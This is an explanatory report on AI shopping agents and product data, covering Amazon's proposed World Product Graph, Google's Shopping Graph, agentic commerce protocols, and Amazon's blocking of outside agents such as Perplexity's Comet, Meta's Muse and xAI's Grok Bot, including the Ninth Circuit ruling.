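A brand also can't keep its products out of Amazon's data just by refusing to send a feed. The Independent reports that Chua, who owns a small brand, had the same complaint about inaccurate listings as the stationery seller Sarah Burzio. Amazon said it takes such information from a brand's own site and that businesses can opt out at any time, and it removed Chua's products after she asked. Opting out would be less useful to a company like P&G because so many other shops also describe its products. If P&G doesn't supply its own data, Amazon's database may use those shops' descriptions instead.

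Visibility probably matters more to the largest companies. P&G's finance chief, Andre Schulten, told analysts early in 2026 that improving how products appear on retail websites, including their descriptions and claims, was a top priority, according to Digital Commerce 360. He said "the most urgent thing" was for the core brand to look as strong as possible on the landing page. The *Four Interventions* section of P&G's 2026 annual report says online shoppers typically see only the first two pages of results. An AI assistant may recommend just three or four products, so being left out would hurt a brand more.

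Software companies that want to sell to brands make the same argument. Google Cloud tells consumer-goods makers to "treat your product data as your new packaging", since AI agents will choose products by their specifications and certifications. Google sells software for this and has its own product database, so it isn't a neutral adviser. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* suggests that feeds for Shop Direct could become "a direct line" into Amazon's chat shopping.

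But there is no evidence that Amazon would give contributors a better place in its answers. Complete data might help a detergent appear when someone asks for one without perfume, because the software could confirm that it qualifies. If every detergent maker sent equally good data, though, none would gain much over the others. Each would still have to take part, because any that stayed out could disappear from the answers.

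The prospect of fewer returns is a weaker reason for these three companies to supply data than it is for most. Better data might prevent some returns of vacuum cleaner filters, but few people return cola or washing powder.

Coca-Cola and P&G might value information about shoppers most. Coca-Cola's finance chief, John Murphy, told an investor conference that one of the company's core tasks was to "marry" its own data with "the customer data" to create "a sort of new intelligence", according to Business Chief's *Coca-Cola Rewires its Operating Model Around Agentic AI*. P&G describes combining its shopper research with retailers' extensive customer data in a way that it says protects privacy. Amazon has records of what hundreds of millions of people ask its assistant. If it offered brands a summary of those questions in exchange for product data, many would find the offer hard to refuse, though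 nothing in the Reuters article suggests that Amazon has made one.

### What the companies have said about AI shopping

P&G has been the clearest on this subject. At an investor conference on February 19, 2026, its executives cited shopping agents and AI search as reasons for closer partnerships with retailers, and listed "structured data platforms" among the company's strengths (summarized in P&G, 2026). In its annual report, P&G goes a little further, saying that agents and AI search "are fundamentally reshaping" how people discover, choose and buy its brands.

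P&G is also building the systems it would need for a feed. According to Digital Commerce 360, Jejurikar said early in 2026 that the company had a structured data lake (a large central store of company data) and would need 12 to 18 months to spread the tools built on it more evenly across the business. That work would finish between early and mid-2027, shortly before the launch date in Amazon's memo. AllMind's transcript shows that by July, P&G's teams were using "programmatic shelf tools" based on the data lake, and some work took hours instead of weeks.

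Coca-Cola has said more about its data in general. FoodNavigator's *Inside Coca‑Cola’s 2026 growth playbook* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the company created the post of chief digital officer for Sedef Salingan Sahin, who was to integrate "the company's digital network" from the end of March. The appointment is equally consistent with wanting to share product data more easily and with wanting better advertising.

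P&G's remarks make a trial with Amazon quite believable but don't confirm one. P&G talks about partnerships with retailers in general, and Walmart, its largest customer, would also be an obvious candidate.

### Why a brand might hold back

Amazon already has a lot of power over its suppliers. EMARKETER expects it to account for 39.5% of US online retail sales in 2026. P&G makes 20% of its sales online, across all retailers. The July call included a small example of how one retailer's decisions can affect a supplier. P&G's North American sales fell 1% in the quarter to June, although shoppers bought 2% more of its products. The company attributed that gap partly to Amazon moving Prime Day into June, which brought forward spending on promotions, and partly to retailers running down their stocks.

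A product graph could increase this dependence if shoppers, and perhaps other companies' agents, came to treat Amazon as the main source of product facts. The terms might also get worse once brands relied on it. Amazon doesn't currently charge commission on Shop Direct sales, but it could later, and EMARKETER calls monetization the remaining question.

A brand can limit the risk by sending the same data to everyone. Amazon is not the only company asking for it, since Google added new structured attributes for product feeds in September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Google Agentic Updates Mean Shorter Commerce Timelines* (2026). Brands therefore have a good reason to refuse any exclusive deal, and the data they contribute may give Amazon little advantage over its competitors.

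Other retailers might also object to Amazon having data on packs made only for them, though they probably wouldn't mind it having a list of ingredients. Manufacturers often make a special size for one chain, partly because this makes it harder for shoppers to compare prices. If P&G told Amazon exactly how a warehouse chain's detergent differed from the ordinary bottle, Amazon could work out the price per wash and show shoppers which was cheaper. The chain might then question P&G's decision to share the data.

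*P&G's revenue miss shows limits of CPG pricing power* (EMARKETER) argues that AI search and agents make partnerships with retailers more important, because these tools influence shoppers' decisions before they see the brand's own marketing. A brand that upset its other retailers to please Amazon would therefore take a considerable risk.

### Amazon's own brands and other companies' data

Amazon also competes with some of its suppliers by selling products under its own brands. Household goods brands are especially exposed to this competition. Only 29% of consumers worldwide mainly buy branded detergents and cleaning products, while 42% buy branded and shops' own products equally, according to survey figures from the consultancy Simon-Kucher, cited by EMARKETER. Amazon has sold its own versions of common allergy tablets and painkillers, which compete with Bayer's.

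The most detailed allegations about how Amazon used other companies' data come from a 2021 Reuters investigation, which examined thousands of pages of emails, strategy papers and business plans from Amazon's business in India. According to Verdict's summary, the documents suggested that employees copied popular products and adjusted search results so that Amazon's versions ranked higher. When John Miller shirts sold well, employees decided to "follow measurements of" the brand for Amazon's own shirts. They also used private data on other brands to plan Solimo, an Amazon brand that later sold health and household goods in the US and UK. A 2016 document contained plans to work with the same factories as the original brands so that the copies would match their quality.

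Amazon told Reuters that it couldn't confirm the documents because it hadn't seen them, and that it believed the allegations were "factually incorrect and unsubstantiated". It also said it ranked search results by relevance, whether or not a product was one of its private brands. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had told a congressional hearing in 2020 that company policy banned using individual sellers' data to help its own brands, but that he couldn't guarantee nobody had ever broken it.

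The Indian case is only partly comparable. The most valuable information there was probably which shirts sold well, and a product feed contains no sales figures. Anyone who wants to copy a detergent can read the label in a shop. But a clothing brand might put exact measurements in a feed, and Amazon already knows what its customers search for. If Amazon also knew which products a brand planned to launch or discontinue, it could time its own products better. A cautious brand could share everything on the label and leave out its plans.

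The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, objected that Amazon used private data from outside sellers to guide its own retail business. It closed the case in December 2022, without deciding whether Amazon had broken the law, after Amazon made binding commitments. Amazon agreed not to use non-public data about independent sellers' activity on its marketplace, such as their revenue, shipments and stock, to compete with them. The commitment applies to Amazon's employees and automated systems, and covers both its own brands and the other brands it sells. It lasts five years, so it will expire in late 2027 or 2028, not long after the date on the imaginary press release.

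That promise may not protect a brand that contributes to World Product Graph. It covers sellers' activity on the marketplace, whereas the new feeds would include products that nobody sells there. Many large manufacturers also sell to Amazon wholesale, so they may not count as independent sellers. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest online platforms, has no expiry date and is somewhat broader. It bars Amazon from using businesses' non-public data to compete with them, including data they "provide" as well as data they generate, but it only covers data provided or generated in connection with their use of its marketplace. A brand that wanted firmer protection, or any protection of this kind outside Europe, would probably have to write it into its contract with Amazon.

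## How does the plan compare with Google's Shopping Graph?

Google's Shopping Graph is much like the database Amazon's staff proposed. It stores product listings from shops across the web and feeds them into Google's search results and AI shopping features. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), says in *The AI platform shift and the opportunity ahead for retail* that it has been running since 2021.

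Google's Shopping Graph has grown quickly. Google's *Working with merchants to give you more ways to shop*, published the year the graph began, gives a figure of over 24 billion listings. Google reported more than 35 billion in 2023 and, in *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*, more than 50 billion by November 2025. The latest figure, over 60 billion, comes from *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop*, published in May 2026.

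Pichai said in January 2026 that Google refreshes more than 2 billion listings every hour. That was about 4% of the total at the time, so refreshing a different 4% each hour would cover the whole graph in about 25 hours. But Google probably updates popular products many times a day and obscure ones less often, so a shopper can't work out from the hourly figure how old the price of a particular vacuum cleaner filter is.

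### What Google collects and how it uses it

Brands and shops send Google much of the data in its Shopping Graph. Shops use a service called Merchant Center, and manufacturers can use a similar one called Manufacturer Center, according to Google's *Sources of shopping info*. Google also takes details from web pages and draws on images, reviews and YouTube videos. These help answer questions that a seller's description may not, such as how a puffer coat performs in very cold weather.

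Google's Shopping Graph supplies data to ordinary search results, advertisements and YouTube. It also supplies AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search engine, and Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Someone choosing between moisturizers in AI Mode can get a comparison table that includes reviewers' opinions of how each one feels on the skin.

Google's newest shopping feature, Universal Cart, holds products from several shops at once. It became available in the US on October 15, 2026, in Search and the Gemini app, according to *An intelligent new shopping cart* (Ganapathy, 2026). The cart tracks price drops and can alert shoppers when a product is back in stock. Google plans to offer it next in Canada, Australia and the UK, but hasn't put the EU on its roadmap, according to *Google launches Universal Cart in the US* (Constantin, 2026).

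When Google announced the cart in May, its example was a shopper building a PC from parts sold by different retailers. The cart would warn her about incompatible parts and suggest others. According to Amazon's staff, people leave Amazon to research questions like this. Google credits the cart's abilities to its Gemini models, so, unlike the system in the World Product Graph memo, the cart may work out from the specifications whether two parts are compatible, without a stored "fits" link between them. Google gave no accuracy figures for these warnings.

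Google's agents can also handle the purchase in two ways. With what Google calls agentic checkout, its software buys the product on the shop's own website when the shopper tells it to. With the newer method, the shopper pays with Google Pay without leaving Google, and Google's systems exchange the order details directly with the shop's. Google says the shop remains the seller of record, the company that legally makes the sale. Google extended the newer method to Canada in November 2026, according to *Google Brings UCP Direct Checkout To AI Mode In Canada* (Osmundson, 2026). It was also available in Australia and India by December 1, according to *Google Expands AI Mode Purchases To US, Australia, and India* (Schwartz, 2026).

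### How a shop's product gets in

Suppose Shop A, from the earlier invented example, wants Google to list the Dunmere DF-210 filter. Google's *Add products automatically from your online store* and its other help pages describe a process roughly like this:

1. Shop A opens a Merchant Center account and proves that it owns its website.
2. It uploads a product feed, or lets Google build one. In the second case Google scans the site for product pages, reads the structured data on them and turns each product into a listing.
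3. Google checks the site for new products and changes at least once every 24 hours.
4. If the price in Shop A's feed differs from the price on its page, Google can correct the listing, a service described in Google's *Allow Merchant Center to update product information automatically*.

Google makes shops do some of the hardest work of building a product graph. According to Google's *Cost-free listings for products*, a shop that wants a free listing must supply the product's barcode number (GTIN), or the manufacturer's part number if the manufacturer didn't assign a GTIN. It must also mark bundles and multipacks and give all the colours of one product the same group number. Amazon's researchers had to train software to work out many of these details from sellers' text. Amazon could set the same rules for companies that send it feeds, but neither Amazon nor Google can impose them on pages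 it only crawls.

In return, the shop's products can appear free in Search, Maps, YouTube, Gemini and elsewhere, though Google doesn't promise to show them. Google had stopped charging commission on these sales by 2021. It earns money when people click on advertisements, so a shop can pay for a more prominent place.

The shop has limited control over this. It can hide single products, stop Google from building a feed, and turn off free listings, which are on by default. But Google may still show product details it has crawled, even if the shop has never had an account. To keep a product out of Google's results, the shop has to put a "noindex" tag on the page, which also removes the page from ordinary search. Few shops could accept that for their whole range, so most have agreed to the crawling only in the sense that they want people to find them on Google.

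### The two compared

In the table, "reported" means the entry comes from the internal document as Reuters described it in The Jerusalem Post. "Known" means that Amazon has said it publicly or that anyone can see it on Amazon's site.

| | Google's Shopping Graph | World Product Graph |
|---|---|---|
| State of completion | In use since 2021 | Reported: a proposal, with an aspirational date of October 1, 2027 |
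| Coverage | Over 60 billion listings | Reported: virtually every item on sale. Unknown: how much Amazon has so far |
| Means of collection | Feeds, crawled pages, reviews, videos | Reported: continuous data from some brands and retailers, plus crawling |
| Merchants' consent | Shops choose to send feeds; Google crawls unless they opt out | Reported: some brands have signed up. Unknown: whether Amazon would ask before crawling |
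| Freshness | More than 2 billion listings refreshed an hour | Unknown |
| Purchases and returns | Details of orders placed through Google's own checkout; less about other sales | Known: Amazon has records for its own shop. Unknown: whether it would use them here |
| Source of revenue | Mainly advertisements | Known: Amazon earns from sales, sellers' fees and advertisements. Unknown: whether it would charge for the data |
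| Where the sale takes place | Usually on the shop's site, sometimes on Google | Known: Shop Direct sends people to other shops. Unknown: whether this database would do the same |

The most important difference, shown in the first row, is that anyone can use Google's product today and find its faults, whereas Amazon's staff could describe theirs as it would be if everything worked. It would be fairer to compare the Shopping Graph with Shop Direct, and Google is far ahead there in the number of countries and uses.

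### Listings and products

Google's 60 billion is a count of listings, and one product can have thousands of them. Google's example of a listing is a Clinique foundation in the shade "Spice", on sale at Sephora's Fifth Avenue store in New York. The same shade at another Sephora store would presumably be a second listing. If 250 stores each stocked a foundation in 40 shades, it would account for 10,000 listings. The DF-210 filter would have three, one for each website that lists it.

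Google itself has sometimes blurred the difference between listings and products. In an April 2026 post about shopping in India, Google (2026) described the graph as a collection of "more than 50 billion of the world's products". The graph almost certainly contains far fewer products than that. If the average product had 20 listings, 60 billion listings would cover 3 billion products, and with 200 listings per product, they would cover 300 million. Google could probably give a better estimate, because it groups different shops' offers for the same item in some of its search results, but it advertises the larger total, the number of listings.

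The growth figure has the same problem. Search Engine Land's *Google Search Universal Cart, expands UCP and AP2* reports that the graph grew from 50 billion to 60 billion listings within the year. Some of the extra 10 billion listings may be for new products, but others could be for existing products at more branches of the same chains or in more countries.

Amazon's closest figure is the more than 100 million products in Shop Direct in March 2026. Comparing the two figures doesn't show that Google's database is 600 times as large, because Amazon's leaves out everything in its own shop, and it isn't clear whether a product sold by two outside merchants counts once or twice. The World Product Graph memo's goal of "virtually every item" doesn't provide a comparable figure either, since Amazon could reach it with a few billion records if it stored each product once.

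A larger database also doesn't mean that shoppers see more products. *Google's Heiko Hotz pitches 60 billion listings as fuel for shopping agents* (Rijo, 2026) cites a July 2026 study by Productrise that found 95% fewer products in AI Mode than in standard search. At that rate, a page of 80 products would shrink to four. Shoppers may prefer the shorter list, but the quality of the data on each product and how the software ranks products can then matter more than the total number of products in the database.

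### Google's reach and Amazon's sales records

Google's main advantage is that it already crawls the web for its search engine. Shops have let its crawler in for decades because they want to appear in search results, and many arrange the code of their pages to suit it. Most people also start their product research on Google, which gives shops a reason to keep their Merchant Center data in order. In the LinkedIn post that Rijo examined, Heiko Hotz, a Google employee who used to work for Amazon, contrasted the Shopping Graph with "closed marketplaces". He argued that the graph's breadth and freshness make Google a natural partner for companies building shopping agents. There is a similar hope that outside agents might consult Amazon's database, but if they can already get good product data from Google, Amazon will have to offer something more.

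Amazon's graph could offer evidence of what happens after a purchase. Suppose Dunmere's website wrongly lists the DF-210 filter as fitting a newer machine, the Swift 5. Google could copy the mistake and show it to everyone who asks. Amazon might notice that a third of Swift 5 owners who buy the filter return it and give "doesn't fit" as the reason. Its software could then flag the claimed fit as doubtful, even though the manufacturer supplied it. Google generally learns less about sales on other companies' sites.

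Google has started to close this gap. Its *Order lifecycle implementation* (2026) explains how shops that take orders through Google's new checkout send Google updates on each order's status, delivery and later adjustments. The Universal Commerce Protocol's record format has an optional field for these adjustments, which can include returns and refunds. Google will therefore learn more about returns as more orders go through its checkout, but only for the shops that take part.

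Amazon's other advantages are smaller than they look. It has a huge number of customer reviews, but Google collects reviews too, from shops, specialist review companies and its own programme. Amazon can promise delivery by a certain day, whereas Google depends on each shop to deliver. But Amazon's delivery promise and its records of purchases and returns cover only goods it handles, and World Product Graph is meant to add the ones it doesn't.

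Amazon could still learn about some products it doesn't sell from its reviews. For example, a reviewer who buys a DF-210 on Amazon may mention that it fits her Swift 4 Pet, a machine Amazon has never sold. Millions of reviews could give Amazon a good deal of this information. I expect it to do better than Google on spare parts and accessories, and worse on prices and stock at other shops.

### Why give a shop what you give a search engine?

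A merchant takes a bigger risk by sending its data to Amazon than to Google, because Amazon may sell the same product. Suppose Shop A cuts the price of the DF-210 filter from $14 to $11 and sends the new price to both companies. Google can show Shop A as the cheapest seller and send it customers. If Amazon sells the filter for $12, it can match the new price within minutes, before Shop A has gained much from the cut. Amazon could find the price on Shop A's public page, but it would get it sooner from a feed, which might also include how many filters were in stock.

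The risk depends on what the merchant sells. A small brand that sells a coffee machine only on its own website has something Amazon lacks, so it might gain customers from a listing and lose little. A retailer that sells the same machines as Amazon has much less to gain. This may be why the companies Reuters named as contributors are all manufacturers. If retailers mostly stay away, Amazon would have good product descriptions from manufacturers but would have to crawl other shops to find out which ones stock the products and at what price.

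Many merchants have already accepted a similar bargain. Independent sellers on Amazon's marketplace compete with Amazon and pay it fees because customers shop there. Amazon doesn't need merchants' trust if it brings them enough sales. Shop Direct brings them some sales, though probably few for its size.

Google is also becoming more like a shop. With the new checkout, Google promises merchants "full control over your customer relationships and data", but, as with Amazon's Buy for Me, the customer may never visit the merchant's site. Webster (2026), in *Google’s Next Big Bet Is a Business It’s Never Won*, argues that AI is reducing what Google earns per search and that Google is looking to commerce to make up the difference. If Google began charging for sales as well as clicks, merchants would have more reason to treat it as they treat Amazon, though it would still have no stock of its own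 to sell in place of theirs.

### Other product indexes

Amazon would also have competition from companies that don't need to crawl. Shopify, whose software runs millions of online shops, has a catalogue of more than 1 billion products, according to EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents*. AI agents can search it and prepare an order, which the buyer then approves. Because these shops run on its software, Shopify already has their product descriptions, prices and stock levels. It has much less data on products that none of them sell. Shopify also supplies data to its competitors, and has worked with Google since 2021 to get its merchants' products into Google's results.

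OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, depends more on what merchants send it. *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* (Southern, 2026) reports that a growing share of ChatGPT's product suggestions comes from sources connected by a feed. In September 2026, OpenAI and Shopify began letting US merchants link their shops to ChatGPT and advertise there, according to *Shopify becomes OpenAI’s first e-commerce partner with ChatGPT Ads integration* (Nichols, 2026).

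OpenAI has been less successful at taking orders. By November it had ended a checkout initiative and refocused its business tools on helping people find companies and products, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* reports. This fits the Black Friday figures, in which many people used AI to choose a product but hardly any let it buy one. The change also puts OpenAI in more direct competition with World Product Graph, which is mainly meant to help people choose.

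### Protocols for shopping by agent

To buy something, an AI agent has to exchange information with the shop, and for a long time each pairing of agent and shop needed its own connection. Fifty agents and fifty shops would need 2,500 connections. With a protocol, a shared set of rules for the exchange, each company builds one connection that works with all the others, for a total of 100.

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. Google followed in January 2026 with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which it developed with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. Google's new checkout uses UCP. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining UCP*, describes how it works:

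1. The shop publishes a file at a standard address on its website, listing what its systems can do, such as search, checkout and discounts.
2. The agent sends the address of a similar file of its own with every request.
3. The shop's software finds the functions that both support and uses the newest version they share.
4. The agent opens a checkout session and sends the order, and the shop returns the price.

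In Google's demonstration, an agent orders a $35 bouquet from a flower shop with a 10% discount code, and the shop's software returns a total of $31.50. Under a related standard, the Agent Payments Protocol, the shopper names the brands and products she wants and sets a spending limit, and the software keeps a record of her instructions that the merchant can check later.

UCP has impressive supporters, but only 26 sites had adopted it, according to Rijo's September explainer. Google's caution is part of the reason. US merchants can join through Merchant Center only once Google selects them, and merchants in Canada and Australia have to wait until 2027 for that route (Rijo, 2026, *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub*).

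It is too early to call UCP the winner. When Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) announced five new members of its technical council in April, it claimed that the industry was converging on UCP as "the single open standard". Less than six months later, one of the five, Meta, was developing another standard for how personal agents deal with businesses. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) lists Shopify, Stripe and Walmart, which also support UCP, among the new standard's other backers. The two standards may serve different purposes. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because probably none will. In November, AI companies were reportedly working together on common rules to let their agents communicate, according to PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic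 Fragmentation* (2026).

These protocols could make part of a world catalogue less necessary. UCP lets an agent search a shop's products directly, so it can get today's price from the shop instead of relying on a copy in someone's database. But the agent still needs a way to choose which of several million shops to search. A shop's system also can't be expected to record whether its filter fits a machine the shop doesn't sell. Agents would therefore still need an index to find products and the links between them, even if they got prices and placed orders through a protocol.

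Amazon was also among the five companies that joined UCP's council in April. It had not been on Google's list of partners in January (Modern Retail, *Amazon joins Google-backed shopping effort, suggesting a shift in AI strategy*, 2026). Council members review proposed changes to the protocol, so Amazon now has a say in the rules that its competitors' agents will follow. The announcement did not commit Amazon to accepting orders from those agents in its own shop.

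## Which outside AI agents has Amazon blocked, and on what grounds?

In the autumn of 2026, Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse from its store and, according to users, also blocked xAI's agent Grok Bot. Since November 2025 it has also been fighting Perplexity in court over the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. Amazon joined the council for Google's Universal Commerce Protocol in April 2026, but it doesn't seem to have allowed any outside agent to place orders.

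Amazon's stated grounds are that these agents hide their identity, put customers' accounts at risk and access its site without its consent. The first two concerns are partly reasonable. But Amazon also blocks software that identifies itself and never accesses an account, so those two concerns can't fully explain the blocking.

### How Amazon keeps software out

Amazon has four ways to refuse outside software. Some work better against crawlers and others against agents that act in a customer's account.

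| Method | Crawlers that read public pages | Agents in a customer's account |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt, a file in which a website tells automated visitors which pages they may fetch | Works if the crawler obeys | Little effect on an agent in the customer's own browser |
| Conditions of use | Harder to apply, because a crawler needs no account | Apply to the customer, who has agreed to them |
| Technical blocking | Works if Amazon recognises the crawler | Works if Amazon recognises the agent |
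| Lawsuits | Possible | Used against Perplexity |

A robots.txt file can't stop a crawler that ignores it, though the e-commerce analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas told Modern Retail (2025) that "well-behaved" crawlers should respect it. Amazon blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for collecting training material, within two weeks of its announcement in August 2023, according to PPC Land's *Amazon blocks AI bots from major tech companies amid commerce battle*. During 2025, Amazon also took steps against crawlers tied to Meta, Google and Perplexity.

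In November 2025 Amazon added rules against two more OpenAI programs, which Modern Retail (2025) confirmed by checking the site's code. OAI-SearchBot collects pages for OpenAI's search engine. ChatGPT-User fetches a live page when someone asks ChatGPT a question. It acts on that person's behalf but only reads the page. OpenAI's economists estimated that these programs helped answer about 50 million shopping queries a day.

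Amazon's conditions of use ban "any use of data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). The wording covers both kinds of software, but Amazon can enforce it most easily against its own customers, for example by closing an account, which a shop would rather not do to someone trying to buy something.

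### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Comet works like any other browser, except that it includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes what happens when a customer asks it to find something on Amazon:

1. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the customer's browser.
2. It sends them from her computer to Perplexity's servers.
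3. The servers send back instructions on where to go next.
4. Her browser carries out the instructions and exchanges data with Amazon.

The case has largely depended on the last step, because it is the customer's computer that contacts Amazon.

In about November 2024, Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents in its store. Perplexity agreed, then started again when it released its Comet browser. Amazon had told Perplexity before the release that it would not authorize the company's AI products, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Amazon's attempts to keep Comet out failed, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

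Amazon then sent Perplexity a formal demand to stop, which Perplexity called "bullying". Amazon sued on November 4, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person. The suit relies on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, obtained information from it and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

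Perplexity argued mainly that only its users access Amazon's servers. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details at checkout. Amazon replied that the Assistant does far more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself had compared it to an efficient human shopper.

On March 9, 2026, the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out of customers' accounts while the case went on. The judge reasoned that a customer's permission did not count as Amazon's, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains. There was a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, about a company that logged in to Facebook with passwords users had given it. According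 to Mondaq, the rule from that case is that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their logins, and a company that carries on after a formal demand to stop is breaking the law.

The injunction never took effect. On March 17, the day it was due to start, two Ninth Circuit judges put it on hold while Perplexity appeals (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). Some later accounts, including Rijo's, mistakenly say the injunction kept Comet out of Amazon accounts.

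In April, Amazon told the appeals court that Comet was "a textbook violation" of the law. At the June 11 hearing, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of applying a computer fraud law decades older than AI agents, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

On August 4, a three-judge panel threw out the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion depends on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does so without authorization, which the panel took to mean a person or a company. That excluded the Assistant, which the panel considered a tool. Perplexity is a company, but its servers receive screenshots and send instructions without contacting Amazon directly. The panel concluded that the customer accesses Amazon's computers, using the Assistant to enter a site where she already has an account.

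The judges had to explain why *Power Ventures* didn't decide the case. There, Power Ventures's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook, and the court assumed this was access and mostly discussed whether Facebook had authorized it. The judges also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant is more active than that extension, but neither software maker's servers connected to the platform's.

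The panel also worried that if using the Assistant without Amazon's consent were hacking, customers who switched it on might be committing a crime. Courts normally read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, and the panel did so here. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, although California defines access more broadly.

To show harm, Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for a customer. The judges also found this argument weak and abstract, and Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). No court has come closer to testing Amazon's security argument, but the judges had only the record from an early stage of the case, so Amazon could still present better evidence at trial.

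The ruling is also narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Smith wrote, as quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). The panel left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, and whether a more independent agent, or one that contacts Amazon from its maker's servers, would count as accessing the site. A footnote preserves Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) says the ruling "allows Perplexity to shop on Amazon.com", which slightly overstates it, because the judges lifted an order against Perplexity without ordering Amazon to let Comet in.

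### Where the case stands

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider in August, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on September 10.

Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers, and that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law. The August ruling depended on Perplexity's servers never contacting Amazon's, so proof that they did would remove the ruling's main basis.

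The contract claim also has some chance of success. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that the data company hiQ Labs wasn't hacking when it collected public data from LinkedIn. The district court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Amazon may have a harder time than LinkedIn, because its customers are the ones who most clearly agreed to its conditions. It would have to show that Perplexity is also bound by those conditions, or is responsible for getting customers to break them.

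As of early December 2026, the case appears to be still before the district court, with no injunction in force and no decision on the amended complaint. No court has made a final ruling on whether Perplexity is liable.

### Muse

Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, the same month Meta released it. On the evening of September 20, 2026, people using Muse to shop on Amazon began to see a popup with the warning "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use". Bishop (2026) first reported the block that night in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta had declined.

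Constantin collects Amazon's reasons from different outlets. According to Amazon, Meta never told it that Muse would use its store. Muse also doesn't identify itself while it browses, appears to capture and store customers' login details, and scrapes data from their accounts, Amazon says. Amazon also complained that agents bypass the personalized parts of its pages and so show people products unrelated to their shopping history.

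Meta hasn't replied to the block, but it had already said in its launch announcement that Muse "has no visibility into people’s passwords or payment methods", because these go into secure storage that the agent can use without seeing what is inside. The two companies' accounts may both be true, since Meta can store a customer's password, as Amazon alleges, and still keep it from the AI model, as Meta claims. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), however, finds a partial contradiction between them.

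Meta's design mainly protects against the model being tricked into revealing a password. It does less to limit what the agent can do after logging in, when it can presumably see whatever the customer sees, including her address and past orders, and can spend her money. A thief who broke into Meta's storage would also have the passwords. So Amazon has a real concern, though neither company has published evidence that Muse has exposed anyone's account.

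Amazon could have a stronger case against Muse than against Comet. Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot, whereas Comet runs on the customer's own computer. If Meta's machines contact Amazon directly, Meta can't rely on the fact that saved Perplexity in August. It could still argue that a customer who rents or borrows a computer is the one using it. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman compares this to a dispute over Cablevision, which recorded television programmes for subscribers on its own equipment. The court held that the subscribers made the recordings because they pressed the button.

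Amazon has not needed to test this, since its popup works without a court order. Perplexity's victory therefore helped Meta very little.

### Grok Bot

There is less evidence that Amazon has blocked Grok Bot, xAI's personal agent, which can place orders and return goods on shopping sites. On October 15, 2026, an X user posted a screenshot of the warning Amazon showed him when he sent Grok Bot to buy something. It was the same warning Muse's users had seen, according to 字母榜's *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (2026), a Chinese article on Amazon's blocks. His agent could no longer open Amazon's site.

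财联社's *亚马逊封禁AI代理Grok Bot 马斯克快速回应* (2026) also relies on users' reports of the block, and neither article quotes Amazon on it. But Musk treated the block as real, telling users to shop elsewhere and musing about starting a competitor to Amazon. The matching warning makes it very likely that Amazon did block Grok Bot. It is less clear whether Amazon singled out xAI or a general system for detecting agents caught Grok Bot.

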